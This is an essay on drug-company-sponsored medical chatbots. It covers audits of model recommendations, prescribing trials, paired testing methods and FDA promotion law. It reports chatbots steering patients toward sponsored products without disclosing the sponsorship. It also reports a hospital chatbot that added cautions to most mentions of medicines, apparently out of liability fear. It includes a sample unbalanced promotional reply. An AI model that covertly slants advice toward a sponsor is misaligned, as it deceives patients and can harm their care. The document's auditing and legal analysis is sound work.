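A chatbot can also keep naming one drug when nobody has paid for it. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited what 41 models recommend for mental health problems, with no system prompt and no advertising. They wrote 19 cases, each in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the person affected, and paired every version with each of five questions. They asked each model every question three times, which produced 35,055 answers in total. All 41 models named lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant best known as Vyvanse, which American regulators have approved for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and binge-eating disorder. If its maker paid for a chatbot about binge eating and the chatbot repeatedly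 recommended the drug, the repetition alone would not show that the payment had influenced its answers.

Flathers and colleagues also asked 29 of the models to rate long lists of treatments for the same cases, to check whether they were only repeating the names that appeared most often in their training data. The models mostly recommended treatments they rated well. But when the question was about one type of treatment, such as medication, they more often named options they had rated below zero as an initial choice, usually with conditions attached. A patient who asks "What can I take?" may therefore get weaker suggestions than one who asks "What should I do?", whoever the sponsor is. The audit doesn't show whether unsponsored models prefer brands to generics, because it counted a drug's brand and generic names as the same drug.

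### From the answer to the patient's request

A chatbot that strongly favours Drug A won't increase sales of the drug if its users take a generic instead. Nobody seems to have measured whether patients who get a commercially influenced answer then ask a doctor for the drug, so the evidence has to come from related subjects.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people used an AI agent in a task modelled on a large online shop. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards. Most participants did not notice that the agent was trying to persuade them. Patients may be no better at noticing, and they usually know less about migraine drugs than shoppers know about their own tastes. But a shopper can act on a suggestion immediately, whereas a patient has to raise it with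 a doctor and may forget or reconsider before then.

The other source is research on ordinary drug advertising. Eisenberg, Singh and Sood studied 2,874 people at risk of heart disease. Some watched five minutes of advertisements for prescription drugs, and the rest watched ones for other products. Those who saw the drug advertisements were more likely to think well of drug companies, but a better opinion of a company doesn't necessarily lead people to request its medicine. It is also unclear how a chatbot would compare, though a suggestion could well be more persuasive when it doesn't look like an advertisement.

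### From the request to the prescription

An American trial suggests that doctors often go along with what patients ask for, so they may not stop a bad suggestion. For *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 visits to 152 doctors in three cities. The doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors.

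Each actor described the symptoms of either major depression, for which an antidepressant is a standard treatment, or adjustment disorder, a milder and often short-lived reaction to stress for which the case for a drug is much weaker. The researchers also decided at random what the actor would ask for. Some said they had seen a television advertisement for Paxil, an antidepressant, and asked about it by name. Others said they had seen a programme about depression and asked whether a medicine might help. The rest made no request. The figures below are the share of visits in which the doctor prescribed any antidepressant.

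| What the actor asked for | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |
| A medicine, no name given | 76% | 39% |
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |

Asking for a drug made a prescription much more likely in both conditions. An actor portraying adjustment disorder who named Paxil was more than five times as likely to be prescribed an antidepressant as one who asked for nothing, and about as likely as an actor portraying major depression who made the same request. Naming the advertised drug nearly eliminated the difference in prescribing between patients who probably needed an antidepressant and those who probably didn't.

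The trial also offers some support for advertising to patients. Kravitz and colleagues set a minimum standard of care for major depression: an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health professional or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Only 56% of the actors portraying depression who asked for nothing received at least one of these, compared with 90% of those who asked for Paxil and 98% of those who asked about medicine in general. Some patients are undertreated, and prompting them to ask about treatment helps. But for depression, the general request worked slightly better than naming Paxil, and naming Paxil led to more prescriptions for actors portraying adjustment disorder. A chatbot that encouraged people with migraine to ask a doctor about treatment, without naming a drug, might provide much of the benefit with less harm.

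The evidence is old and covers only one class of drug and a single first visit. Some doctors who prescribed after a request for Paxil chose another drug, so the requests helped Paxil's maker less than the table might suggest. An insurer may also refuse to pay for Drug A until the patient has tried a generic.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot affected prescriptions, without tracking what patients requested from their doctors. The experiment ran for a month in a large public hospital in China and covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups. In one group, a random half of the patients with appointments could use an AI chatbot for free before the visit. Patients of the other doctors never had access, which let the researchers check whether doctors who met chatbot users began to treat all their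 patients differently.

The chatbot had no drug-company sponsor, but it was more cautious about medicines than about diagnostic tests. It added a caution to 69.7% of its general mentions of medicines, 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned a diagnostic test, it recommended it without reservations 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company might be held liable for a bad drug recommendation but doesn't pay for an unnecessary test.

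Prescriptions and tests changed in the direction the chatbot advised. Among patients with access, the share who got any prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and the share of visits that included a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so these averages include many people it could not have affected. If the whole difference came from those who did use it, their prescription rate fell by about 27 points (4.6 divided by 0.17) and their testing rate rose by about 16 points. These estimates apply to patients who choose to use such a chatbot. In this hospital, they were more often young, male, employed and on a first visit.

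The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input, while doctors who stressed their own authority hardly changed. This fits the idea that patients raised the advice with their doctors and argued for it, but the evidence is indirect, because doctors might also respond to a clearer account of symptoms. The doctors reported that patients with access described their symptoms better and were less compliant. They didn't change how they treated other patients, and they returned to their usual habits once the experiment ended.

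This is the strongest evidence that slanted advice from a chatbot can change what doctors prescribe, but the advice was slanted toward caution. It may be easier to talk a doctor out of a prescription than into a particular brand, especially in a hospital where 87% of visits end with a prescription. The experiment also can't show what would happen if a chatbot favored one company's drug over an equally good rival, because doctors could switch to the sponsor's drug without changing the total number of prescriptions.

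As a rough calculation, suppose that 1,000 people ask the Drug A chatbot what to take, and that the sponsor's material has the same average effect as the advertisements in the Mount Sinai study. The chatbot would then give Drug A as its main suggestion to about 126 more of them. If one in ten of those people asks a doctor for it, that makes about 13 requests. In the Kravitz trial, naming the drug raised the chance of a prescription by 22 percentage points for major depression and 45 for adjustment disorder, so 13 requests would lead to about three to six extra prescriptions. The one in ten is a guess, and the last step overstates the effect because some doctors in the trial prescribed a rival drug. At the same rate, though, a million conversations would lead to thousands of extra prescriptions. Fewer people would probably drop out between the suggestion and the prescription if the sponsor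 linked its chatbot straight to an online prescriber.

### Labels, separation and paired tests

Shryock reports that Omar and his colleagues suggest telling people when an AI system has been shown advertising, keeping promotional material away from clinical advice, and testing the system with and without the promotion to see whether its recommendations change.

Labels are the cheapest of these measures and, on present evidence, the weakest. In the shopping experiments, the kind of disclosure online shops use appeared insufficient to protect people. This isn't very surprising, since a sponsor's name doesn't show a patient which sentences to distrust, whereas on a page of search results she can at least scroll past the sponsored entries.

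A company also can't rely on the model to disclose the sponsor. The models in the Mount Sinai study mentioned the advertisement in fewer than a third of their free-text answers, and most of the flight assistants that suggested a sponsored airline failed to make the sponsorship clear. For a label to appear reliably, ordinary software has to add it to every answer. None of the experiments tested labels on patients with a real medical problem, who may read them more carefully than shoppers do, or may be too worried to read them at all.

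Keeping advertising separate from medical content has a long history. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, considers it bad practice to sell an advertisement that will appear next to an article about the same product. EBSCO says that some AI reference tools for doctors now do this. EBSCO sells medical reference tools and so has a reason to criticise rivals funded by advertising, but the comparison is fair. A chatbot arguably needs a stricter rule than a journal, because it may have the advertisement in its input when it writes an answer, while people writing journal articles normally don't see the advertisements that will appear beside them.

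A chatbot owner that sells advertising space to drug companies can, in principle, easily keep the advertisements separate from the answers. One program chooses the advertisement and displays it, and the model that writes the answers never receives the advertisement's text. The Mount Sinai results suggest that this would remove the effect the team measured. Separation is much harder when a drug company owns the chatbot, because the company's documents include both the official information on how to take Drug A safely, which the chatbot needs, and material written to sell the drug. The developer could load the approved labels of all the main migraine drugs and leave out every company's brochures, but someone would still have to choose and rank the documents.

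In a paired test, the tester puts the same question to two copies of a chatbot that differ only in the sponsor's material, and compares the answers. The test doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. The Mount Sinai team did this with its advertisements. To test the Drug A chatbot this way, an auditor would make a second copy and replace the sponsor's instructions and documents with neutral ones of similar length, keeping the model, settings and test date the same.

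Suppose the auditor writes 400 different questions from people asking what they can take for migraine, puts each one to both copies, and notes whether Drug A comes first. The results below are invented.

| | Drug A first without the sponsor's material | Another drug first without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A first with the sponsor's material | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Another drug first with it | 20 | 260 | 280 |
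| Total | 90 | 310 | 400 |

Drug A comes first in 90 of 400 answers (22.5%) without the sponsor's material and in 120 (30%) with it, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. To check whether this could be due to chance, the auditor uses McNemar's test, looking only at the 70 questions on which the two copies differed. If the sponsor's material had no effect, those 70 should split about evenly. They split 50 to 20 in favour of Drug A, and a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 tests. The true difference is probably between about 3.5 and 11.5 points.

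Asking both copies the same questions makes the test more sensitive, because some questions lead to Drug A more often than others and pairing keeps that variation out of the comparison. If the auditor had asked each copy a different set of 400 questions and got the same percentages, the chance of a difference that large would be about one in 60.

Language models are partly random, as the 20 questions that moved away from Drug A illustrate. The auditor should therefore also run the neutral copy twice on the same questions to measure how often its answers change by chance. The 400 questions also need to differ substantially from one another, because 40 questions repeated ten times would provide much less information.

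The copies can differ without steering if the sponsor's documents contain good evidence that the neutral ones lacked, for example that Drug A helps people for whom the generics haven't worked. A doctor could read the 50 answers that moved toward Drug A and check whether anything those users said justified the change. If they had only asked what to take, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

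Scoring also needs care, because people usually hand it to another AI model when there are thousands of answers. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the flight experiment, they gave the scoring model too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned nothing and their software recorded every answer as "unclear". They measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, when the original study implied something near 65%. A drug company could make the same mistake in good faith and announce that its chatbot had passed. The remedy is to have people score a sample as well, as Flathers and colleagues did when two people independently coded each of 300 responses.

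A test that found no bias towards the sponsor wouldn't stay valid for long. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time in the replication, while the original figures implied about 71%, and Maier and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. That change helped users, but the next one might not, so a sponsor would have to repeat the test whenever it or its supplier altered the model, the documents or the instructions. Outsiders can't run the same test, because any unsponsored chatbot they used for comparison would differ from the sponsored one in many other ways. Only the company and its developer can make a copy that differs in sponsorship alone, unless they give an independent auditor access or a regulator makes them do so.

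## When United States law treats a chatbot's answer as drug promotion

Under its drug-promotion rules, the FDA can object to a chatbot's answer only if the answer promotes a particular drug and the drug's maker is responsible for that answer. Both points are clear when a drugmaker runs a television advertisement for its drug, but both can be in doubt with a chatbot. A generative chatbot may also start promoting a drug halfway through a conversation because of what the user asked.

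### Labeling, advertising and misbranding

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main American statute on medicines, divides what a company publishes about a prescription drug into labeling and advertising. Congress defined labeling as "written, printed, or graphic matter" that is on a product or its container, or that accompanies the product. This includes the approved label. Most other material in which the maker describes the drug, apart from advertising, is promotional labeling. The FDA's dated list of labeling examples includes brochures, calendars and lantern slides. The Act does not define advertising. The FDA's regulations mention notices in journals, magazines and newspapers, and broadcasts by radio, television and telephone, but neither this list nor the one for labeling includes chatbots.

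Promotional labeling must be truthful, give a balanced account of a drug's benefits and risks, and reveal important facts, including the possible consequences of using the drug as the material suggests. The company must generally provide the full prescribing information with the labeling. An advertisement must include the drug's generic name, its ingredients, and a short summary of its side effects, its effectiveness and when people should not take it.

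A company that breaks these rules makes its drug "misbranded", even if nothing is wrong with the medicine itself. A drug is misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading in any respect. Misleading advertising also makes a drug misbranded, as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, noted in a September 2025 fact sheet. Shipping misbranded drugs across state lines is illegal, and for the basic offence prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The maker of Drug A would therefore gain little by pointing out that nobody wrote its chatbot's answers in advance. It would do better to argue that the answers are neither labeling nor advertising.

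### The 2023 draft guidance on software

The FDA's draft guidance *Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software* (September 2023) covers software that a drug company, or someone acting for it, gives to users and whose output "supplements, explains, or is otherwise textually related to" one of the company's drugs. The FDA calls anything this software presents to a patient, carer or health professional "end-user output" and considers all of it labeling, whether or not the software is also a medical device.

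End-user output includes sounds and screen displays, "whether static or dynamic". That wording fits a generative chatbot, though the draft's examples are older kinds of software: an app that records when a patient swallows a pill containing a sensor, a symptom diary, and an insulin dose calculator. The FDA looks at what appears on the user's screen, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

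The next step is to decide which type of labeling the output is. It may belong with the approved label if the software is essential to using the drug safely and effectively, or if the company has shown in good clinical studies that patients do better with the software than without it. The FDA also considers whether the software takes data directly from a device sold with the drug, such as an inhaler that records each puff. If it does, the prescribing information should usually mention the connection, but the output generally remains promotional labeling unless the company has shown a clinical benefit. The Drug A chatbot meets none of these conditions, so its answers about Drug A would be promotional labeling. The company would have to submit them to the FDA but would not have to wait for approval.

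In one FDA (2023) example, an insulin maker changes only a logo in its app but must still send the new version to the agency, because the app's output mentions the insulin by name. By that standard, a single mention of Drug A would be enough to bring software within the draft's scope.

The maker of Drug A can reasonably argue that the draft does not cover its chatbot, but winning that argument would achieve little. The FDA describes the software covered by the draft as given out "for use with" a prescription drug, and its examples help people who are already taking one. A person with pain behind one eye, who may never have heard of Drug A, is hardly using the chatbot with it. But a brochure from the maker that explained Drug A to people who had never taken it would be promotional labeling under the Act itself, and it is hard to see why the same words on a screen would not be.

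In late April 2026, the FDA's website still listed the document as a draft, "not for implementation". *Advancing Prescription Drug Use‑Related Software*, a 2026 brief from the American Telemedicine Association's advocacy arm, also treats it as unfinished and asks the FDA for an updated version. The brief does not object to treating output as labeling. Its main complaint is that the FDA wrote too much about software connected to devices, when most products in development stand alone. It also wants more of these standalone products to qualify for a place in the approved label. Even a final guidance would only describe the FDA's current thinking. A company could disagree, and a court would decide by reading the Act.

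### The dispute over the word "labeling"

The FDA's position rests on *Kordel v. United States*, a Supreme Court case from 1948. Lelord Kordel sold compounds of vitamins, minerals and herbs, and supplied shops with pamphlets about what these products could do. He had shipped some pamphlets separately, so he argued that they did not "accompany" the products and were not labeling. The Court disagreed, holding that a pamphlet need not be physically attached to a product to accompany it, and that the "textual relationship" between them is what matters.

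The FDA gave its fullest account of how this applies to software in an earlier notice, *Prescription Drug-Use-Related Software; Establishment of a Public Docket; Request for Comments* (2018). An app accompanies a drug if it explains how to use the drug, for example by reminding the patient to take a dose, or if it supplements the drug's use, for example by letting a doctor send new dosing instructions. The app and the drug also share an origin, the company, and a destination, the patient. The FDA concluded that they are part of one integrated distribution programme, a factor the Court had also considered in *Kordel*.

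Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, a firm that advises drug companies, think the FDA reads the case too broadly. In *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance Outlining Its Regulatory Approach to Prescription Drug Use* (2023), they point out that the Court also asked whether the pamphlets were an "essential supplement" to the label on the package. If a textual relationship alone is enough, they argue, labeling could include any company software that mentions one of its drugs, and perhaps software that only summarises what the drug is approved for. They believe this exceeds the FDA's authority, raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment, and may discourage companies from making useful tools. According to AgencyIQ's *Following a 2018 draft framework, FDA unveils long-awaited PDURS draft guidance*, several commenters had made a related complaint about the 2018 proposal. They said the FDA seemed to treat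 software output as labeling because it accompanies a drug, without showing that the output is labeling in its own right.

The FDA has broadened its summary of *Kordel*. In its 2018 notice, the agency described the case as covering materials that "supplement or explain" a product. In 2023, it added the words "otherwise textually related." The Court mentioned a textual relationship to explain why a pamphlet didn't have to travel in the same box as the product. That reasoning doesn't imply that every text mentioning a product is labeling, so the lawyers' objection has some merit.

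But the point matters less if the chatbot tells a user what Drug A treats and how to take it, because that answer explains the drug in the ordinary sense, as Kordel's pamphlets did, and the FDA doesn't need the extra words. A company could still argue that the answer and the drug lack a common destination, since Kordel's pamphlets reached people through the shops that sold his products, whereas most people who use a public migraine chatbot may never take Drug A. A button linking the answer to an online prescriber would weaken that argument considerably. The objection is strongest when Drug A appears once in an accurate list of four medicines, or when the chatbot discusses migraine without naming a drug.

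The free-speech argument is likewise stronger for accurate answers than for misleading ones, because American courts give some protection to truthful commercial speech but none to misleading commercial speech. The FDA therefore has a reasonable case against a chatbot that hides Drug A's effect on blood pressure, but would have a weaker one against a chatbot that steers people by naming Drug A first and gets every fact right.

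### Whose promotion it is

The FDA addressed responsibility in an older draft guidance, *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media* (2014). It wrote the draft mainly to tell companies what they had to submit when they used blogs, social networks, online communities and live podcasts. Like the software guidance, it was still a draft on the FDA's website in late April 2026.

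Under the 2014 draft, a company is responsible for promotion of its products on any site that it owns, controls, creates, influences or operates, or that someone runs on its behalf. Influence "limited in scope" is enough. The company is responsible if it works with the site on the content or has the right to edit, preview or review it, but not if it only gives money, for example through an unrestricted educational grant.

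The table applies this to several versions of the migraine chatbot. In each one, the chatbot has just given an answer that promotes Drug A.

| The maker's connection with the chatbot | Is the maker responsible for the answer? |
|---|---|
| It owns the chatbot | Yes |
| It pays an independent developer and can review the answers or the system prompt | Yes |
| It supplies promotional material but has no say in how the developer uses it | Only for the material it supplied |
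| It gives an independent developer an unrestricted grant | No |
| It has no connection with the chatbot, which is a general assistant | No |

**Company-owned chatbots.** A drug company is responsible for the answers its own chatbot gives, but the rules on promotion apply only to answers that promote a drug. Pfizer owns Health Answers, so its promise to keep the site separate from its drug business would probably not help it under the 2014 test if an answer promoted Nurtec. An answer about vitamin C would probably not count as drug promotion. A company also cannot pass responsibility to the firm that built the language model. The FDA explained in its 2018 notice that its proposal covers an independent developer's software once a drug company licenses the software and distributes it for use with the company's own drug.

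The FDA does not ordinarily treat comments that unaffiliated users post on a company's message board as the company's promotion, as long as the company had no influence on them. A company might instead compare its chatbot to such a board, but the comparison fits only what users type, because the company's own software produces the replies, following a system prompt that the company or its developer wrote.

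Whether a drug maker is responsible for a chatbot it funds depends on facts that outsiders rarely know. Pfizer, for example, gave "financial and educational support" to Ada Health's COVID-19 service. The financial support sounds like the grant in the FDA's example. The educational support might have been only published articles, or it might have included comments on the questionnaire. Only the comments would count as influence, and Ada didn't specify in its announcement which it was.

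The 2023 draft is less exact on this point. It covers software distributed "on behalf of" a drug company and excludes developers who are "unaffiliated" with the company, but the FDA does not define "unaffiliated." A developer that depends on one drug company's grants might not qualify. But the 2014 draft states that money alone does not make a company responsible, so the exclusion probably covers a developer whose grant has no conditions.

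It is harder to decide how the rules apply to a sponsor that supplies documents. On an ordinary website, a reviewer can separate the advertisement from the rest of the page and hold the company responsible for it. A chatbot that retrieves documents mixes the sponsor's material with other sources and rewrites all of it, so the sponsor's part may be impossible to separate. The FDA's examples help if the sponsor also asks the developer to rank its pages first. In one example, a company that suggests where its promotional messages should appear on an independent site must submit the surrounding pages along with the messages. Ranking documents is the closest chatbot equivalent to placing messages on a page, so the sponsor would presumably have to submit the rest of the answer, and perhaps the rest of the conversation.

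If someone asks a general AI assistant about migraine and it recommends Drug A because of something in its training data, Drug A's maker has not promoted the drug. This is true even if the assistant wrongly says that Drug A has no effect on blood pressure, although the same statement from the maker's own chatbot would be misleading labeling. The FDA states in its 2023 draft that the draft doesn't apply to unaffiliated developers, even when they intend people to use their software with a particular drug.

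If the maker buys an advertisement next to the assistant's answers, it is responsible for the advertisement. The Mount Sinai results complicate this, because an advertisement in the model's input may have influenced the answer, in the ordinary sense of the word. But the FDA's examples of influence are mostly editorial, such as reviewing a site's content. A company that bought advertising space without knowing that the model would read its advertisement does not fit these examples well, but one that paid to put its text into the model's input would fit them much better.

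### Where disease awareness ends

Companies can avoid the promotion rules by discussing only a disease. A disease-awareness communication describes a condition, and may urge people to see a doctor, without naming or implying a particular medicine. It is neither labeling nor advertising, because both concern a drug. The FDA applied the same reasoning to software in 2018, when it wrote that it would not regulate output as labeling if the output does not accompany a specific drug.

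It is harder to decide when a message implies a drug. A migraine page in Drug A's colours may do so, and so may a description that fits only one product. In its 2018 notice, the FDA concluded that software output that promotes a drug is promotional labeling even if it also gives information about the disease the drug treats, because the output is still partly promotional. As Ropes & Gray point out, the FDA did not explain in its 2023 draft how it would treat a purely disease-focused function inside software that also discusses the company's drug.

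Disease awareness is hardest to distinguish from drug promotion when only one drug treats the condition. The maker of the only approved medicine for a rare disease might pay for a symptom checker that tells a user, "There is now a treatment for this. Ask your doctor about it." The message names no product, but anyone who follows the advice will hear about one. It would be strange to call this disease awareness just because it omits the name. "These symptoms can be signs of a disease that doctors often miss" is easier to defend, because the patient may benefit from a diagnosis whatever treatment she chooses, even though the maker will benefit too.

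Neither the 2018 notice nor the 2023 draft settles the case where a disease has only one drug. This case is especially likely to arise with symptom checkers, because Ada's drug-company partners want more awareness of rare diseases, which often have few treatments. The answer can also change while the software stays the same. If the FDA approves a rival medicine, "There is now a treatment for this" will no longer identify a single product.

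#### The user with eye pain

The first user of the Drug A chatbot writes, "I get pain behind one eye. What is it?" A careful reply names no medicine, and it doesn't imply Drug A, because cheap generics also treat migraine. On the ordinary view, the reply is disease information, not drug promotion. The FDA could treat it as promotion only by reading "textually related" broadly enough to cover any discussion of the condition that Drug A treats, which is the reading most open to Ropes & Gray's objection.

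A chatbot with a low threshold for suggesting migraine could win the maker new customers without promoting Drug A in the legal sense. If the chatbot failed to mention the warning signs of acute glaucoma, the user could lose her sight, but drug-promotion law would probably still not apply. The FDA recognised this kind of danger in 2018, giving the example of software that tracks heart-failure patients' weight at home and tells them when to call a doctor. If a patient's weight gain is below a certain level, the software gives no alert, which implies that the patient doesn't need to call. The FDA proposed that companies ask for its comments on such output before releasing it, but only where the software is for use with the company's drug.

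#### The user who asks what to take

The second user writes, "What can I take?" The legal status of the reply depends on which medicines the chatbot brings up.

If the chatbot replies that several medicines can help and that a doctor or pharmacist can advise on them, it has not promoted Drug A. If it says that Drug A stops migraine attacks once they begin, it has explained the drug on its maker's behalf, and the reply is promotional labeling on almost any reading. An accurate list of four medicines that includes Drug A is a less clear case. The insulin example suggests that the FDA would treat the list as promotional labeling because the maker's software mentioned the maker's drug, but a court that took a narrower view of *Kordel* might not. A reply that names only the generics is not labeling for Drug A, unless it criticizes them in a way that points the user toward a newer drug.

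A cautious company could therefore instruct its chatbot never to name a medicine. Judging by the Kravitz trial, users deciding what to ask a doctor would probably not lose much. But the chatbot could not help people who already take Drug A and want to know whether it is safe with another medicine.

#### Crossing the line midway

Now suppose that one person sends both messages. She describes the pain behind her eye, and the chatbot says it may be migraine. Then she asks what she can take, and the chatbot names Drug A. If the FDA judged each reply separately, only the second would be promotion. But the second reply may well begin by using the possible diagnosis from the first to promote Drug A: "From what you've told me, this sounds like migraine. Drug A treats migraine attacks once they begin."

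The FDA has some basis for looking at the whole conversation, because its 2014 draft sometimes calls for the pages around a promotional message when a reviewer needs them to understand it. The agency could go further and treat every answer from the chatbot as promotional labeling, on the ground that the software as a whole exists partly to sell Drug A. That would also cover conversations that never mention a medicine, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that companies may talk freely about diseases.

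Judging the conversation as a whole seems the most sensible of these approaches, because that is how the patient experiences it. But it has the odd result that when the chatbot suggests migraine, the suggestion starts as disease information and later becomes part of a promotion because of a question the user chose to ask. The company cannot know at the time which kind of answer it is giving. To be safe, it would have to hold the first answer to the standard for promotion, or make sure that the chatbot never names the company's drug in its answer to the later question.

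The company could separate disease education from drug promotion more clearly by putting them on different pages. It could run one migraine chatbot that discusses no medicines and another, on a plainly branded Drug A site, that does. A link between them would make the separation somewhat less clear, especially if the first chatbot offered it to everyone who might have migraine.

### What the FDA has said about chatbots

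The clearest official mention of chatbots is in the HHS fact sheet of 9 September 2025, released at the start of a wider campaign against misleading drug advertising. HHS announced that the FDA would "close digital loopholes" by expanding its oversight to all promotional activity on social media, including paid influencers, targeted advertising, and "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions".

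This confirms that the government wants to police chatbots, but it doesn't settle much about the Drug A bot. The entry appears under social media, which doesn't usually include a chatbot on a company's own website, although it would be odd for the FDA to police a company's chatbot on Instagram and ignore the same one on the company's home page. HHS also didn't explain whose chatbots it meant, or how the FDA would tell promotion from disease information in a conversation. A fact sheet creates no new powers, and HHS said that the FDA would use its existing authority but interpret it more broadly than before. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray had already challenged that sort of interpretation in the 2023 draft.

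The FDA could clarify when a chatbot's answer counts as promotion by sending a company a letter about one. Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) reports that OPDP posted ten untitled letters, its milder kind of enforcement letter, in the second quarter of 2026. The letters' titles give the company and the drug but not the medium, so they don't show whether any involved a chatbot. *(My FDA, Just Wrote Me) A Letter*, from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, describes two letters about emails to health professionals and a video for consumers. In both, OPDP objected to the overall impression of what the drug was approved for or to an oversimplified account of how to use it, mistakes a chatbot could also make.

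## Fair balance between benefits and risks in a conversation

When a chatbot's answer promotes its sponsor's drug, the sponsor must present the drug's risks comparably to its benefits, which the FDA calls fair balance. Companies know how to do this in a brochure or television advertisement because they decide what comes first and how much space each point gets. In a conversation, the user decides much of that by choosing what to ask, and she can leave before the chatbot mentions any risks.

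### The rules on balance

The main text is 21 CFR 202.1, the FDA's regulation on prescription-drug advertisements. It requires every advertisement to include a summary of side effects, effectiveness and contraindications (reasons not to take the drug), which the FDA calls the brief summary. This summary is usually long, and can fill a page of small print in a magazine, because the company generally has to include every risk in the approved label.

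The company must also balance the advertisement itself. The more it writes about how well the drug works, the more it must write about side effects and contraindications. It shouldn't leave the risks to the summary page, according to the FDA's *Presenting Risk Information in Prescription Drug and Medical Device Promotion* (2009), a draft guidance on both advertising and promotional labeling. (The FDA's website still marked it "not for implementation" in March 2026.)

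Comparable prominence means readers should notice the risks about as easily as the benefits. The regulation lists typography, layout, headlines and white space among the factors that affect this. Most of these matter little in a chat window, where every sentence looks much the same. But a chatbot can still vary the order, length and tone of its sentences, and the regulation's list is open-ended enough to include these factors too.

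An advertisement can also mislead by leaving out facts. Companies must reveal material facts, meaning those important to the audience given the advertisement's claims or the use it suggests. In one FDA example, a migraine drug carries a rare but serious risk of heart attack, and its advertisement gives as much time to frequent, minor side effects as to effectiveness. The agency would probably consider this misleading because the time given to risks went to the minor side effects instead of the risk of heart attack.

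21 CFR 202.1 covers advertisements, but the Drug A chatbot's promotional answers would probably be labeling. The duty to reveal material facts would still apply, because it comes from the Act and covers both. In a webinar for companies, the FDA (2024) also listed fair balance as a requirement for every communication that makes a claim about a drug.

The agency was more cautious in 2009. It wrote that promotion "must" reveal material facts but "should" be balanced, and it cited only 21 CFR 202.1 for balance. A company could therefore argue that fair balance doesn't apply to labeling. That argument wouldn't help if the company's chatbot had failed to mention that Drug A can raise blood pressure, because the omission would break the Act's own rule on material facts.

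### Net impression

The FDA judges promotion by its net impression, which it defined in 2009 as "the message communicated by all elements of the piece as a whole". A piece can be misleading even if every sentence in it is accurate. In one example, a television advertisement correctly lists a cholesterol drug's main risks while loud, upbeat music plays over quick shots of patients doing well. Reviewers consider what a reasonable consumer would take from the piece. If it has several reasonable interpretations and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one.

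OPDP applied this approach in a letter of 31 March 2026 to Amneal about a patient brochure for Alymsys, a cancer drug. According to Covington & Burling, OPDP alleged that the brochure listed general types of cancer without specifying which patients the drug was for or which chemotherapy they had to take with it. Readers could wrongly conclude that Alymsys treats various cancers or works without chemotherapy. The Drug A chatbot would risk a similar objection if it described Drug A only as "a medicine for migraine", because a user might think that it also prevents attacks.

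OPDP went further in a letter about a video for an injectable diabetes medicine. The company had truthfully stated that the drug has "the most FDA-approved uses" in its class, but OPDP objected that this gave a misleading impression of superiority. Lawyers wrote in Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026) that the agency's motive was not entirely clear. The objection makes some sense, since a drug with more approved uses isn't necessarily better for the one condition a patient has. By the same reasoning, an accurate list of four migraine medicines can mislead if it opens with Drug A and calls it the newest. Letters about true statements are also open to the free-speech objections that companies raise over unapproved uses.

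A disclaimer is unlikely to make up for an unbalanced answer. According to *Don't Stop Me Now*, an alert from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory (AGG), disclaimers and fine print will not correct a misleading net impression. AGG's *Gimme Shelter* reports that OPDP repeatedly criticised promotions that buried or played down the risks, even when they included references to safety information. A line under the chat window warning that the software can make mistakes would therefore do little to protect the company.

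### Two replies to "What can I take?"

The second user of the Drug A chatbot asks, "What can I take?" An unbalanced reply might read:

> Drug A treats migraine attacks, so you can get back to your day. You can take it as soon as an attack starts. Like all medicines, it has some side effects. Would you like to speak to a doctor about it today?

A balanced reply might read:

> In adults, Drug A treats migraine attacks once they begin but does not prevent them. It can raise your blood pressure, so a doctor should know if yours is high. Taking it too often can also give you more headaches. A doctor can check whether you have migraine and whether Drug A is safe for you. The prescribing information below lists its other risks.

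| Unbalanced reply | Balanced reply | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "treats migraine attacks" | "treats migraine attacks in adults once they begin" | Gives the approved use in full |
| "so you can get back to your day" | Left out | Drops a promise about daily life that would need its own evidence |
| Nothing about prevention | "It does not prevent them" | Stops the user assuming that she can take it daily |
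| "Like all medicines, it has some side effects" | "Drug A can raise your blood pressure" | Names the risk |
| Nothing about who should take care | "so tell a doctor if yours is high" | Tells the user what to report before taking it |
| Nothing about frequent use | "Taking it too often can also give you more headaches" | Warns people with frequent attacks, who are most likely to overuse it |
| "speak to a doctor about it today" | "A doctor can check whether you have migraine" | Presents the visit as a check on the diagnosis and the drug |
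| No prescribing information | "The prescribing information below" | Supplies what labeling must carry |

The FDA warned in 2009 that phrases such as "Like all medicines, Drug X has some side effects" can minimise the risks listed after them. The unbalanced reply lists no risks after the phrase. The agency also wants companies to be as specific about risks as about benefits, so a chatbot that uses the brand name when it praises the drug should also use it in the blood-pressure warning.

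The balanced reply contains more about risks than about benefits, but the FDA doesn't require equal numbers of benefits and risks. It also doesn't want the chatbot to recite the whole label. Long lists of minor risks make the serious ones harder to understand and remember, and the agency considers over-warning a problem too.

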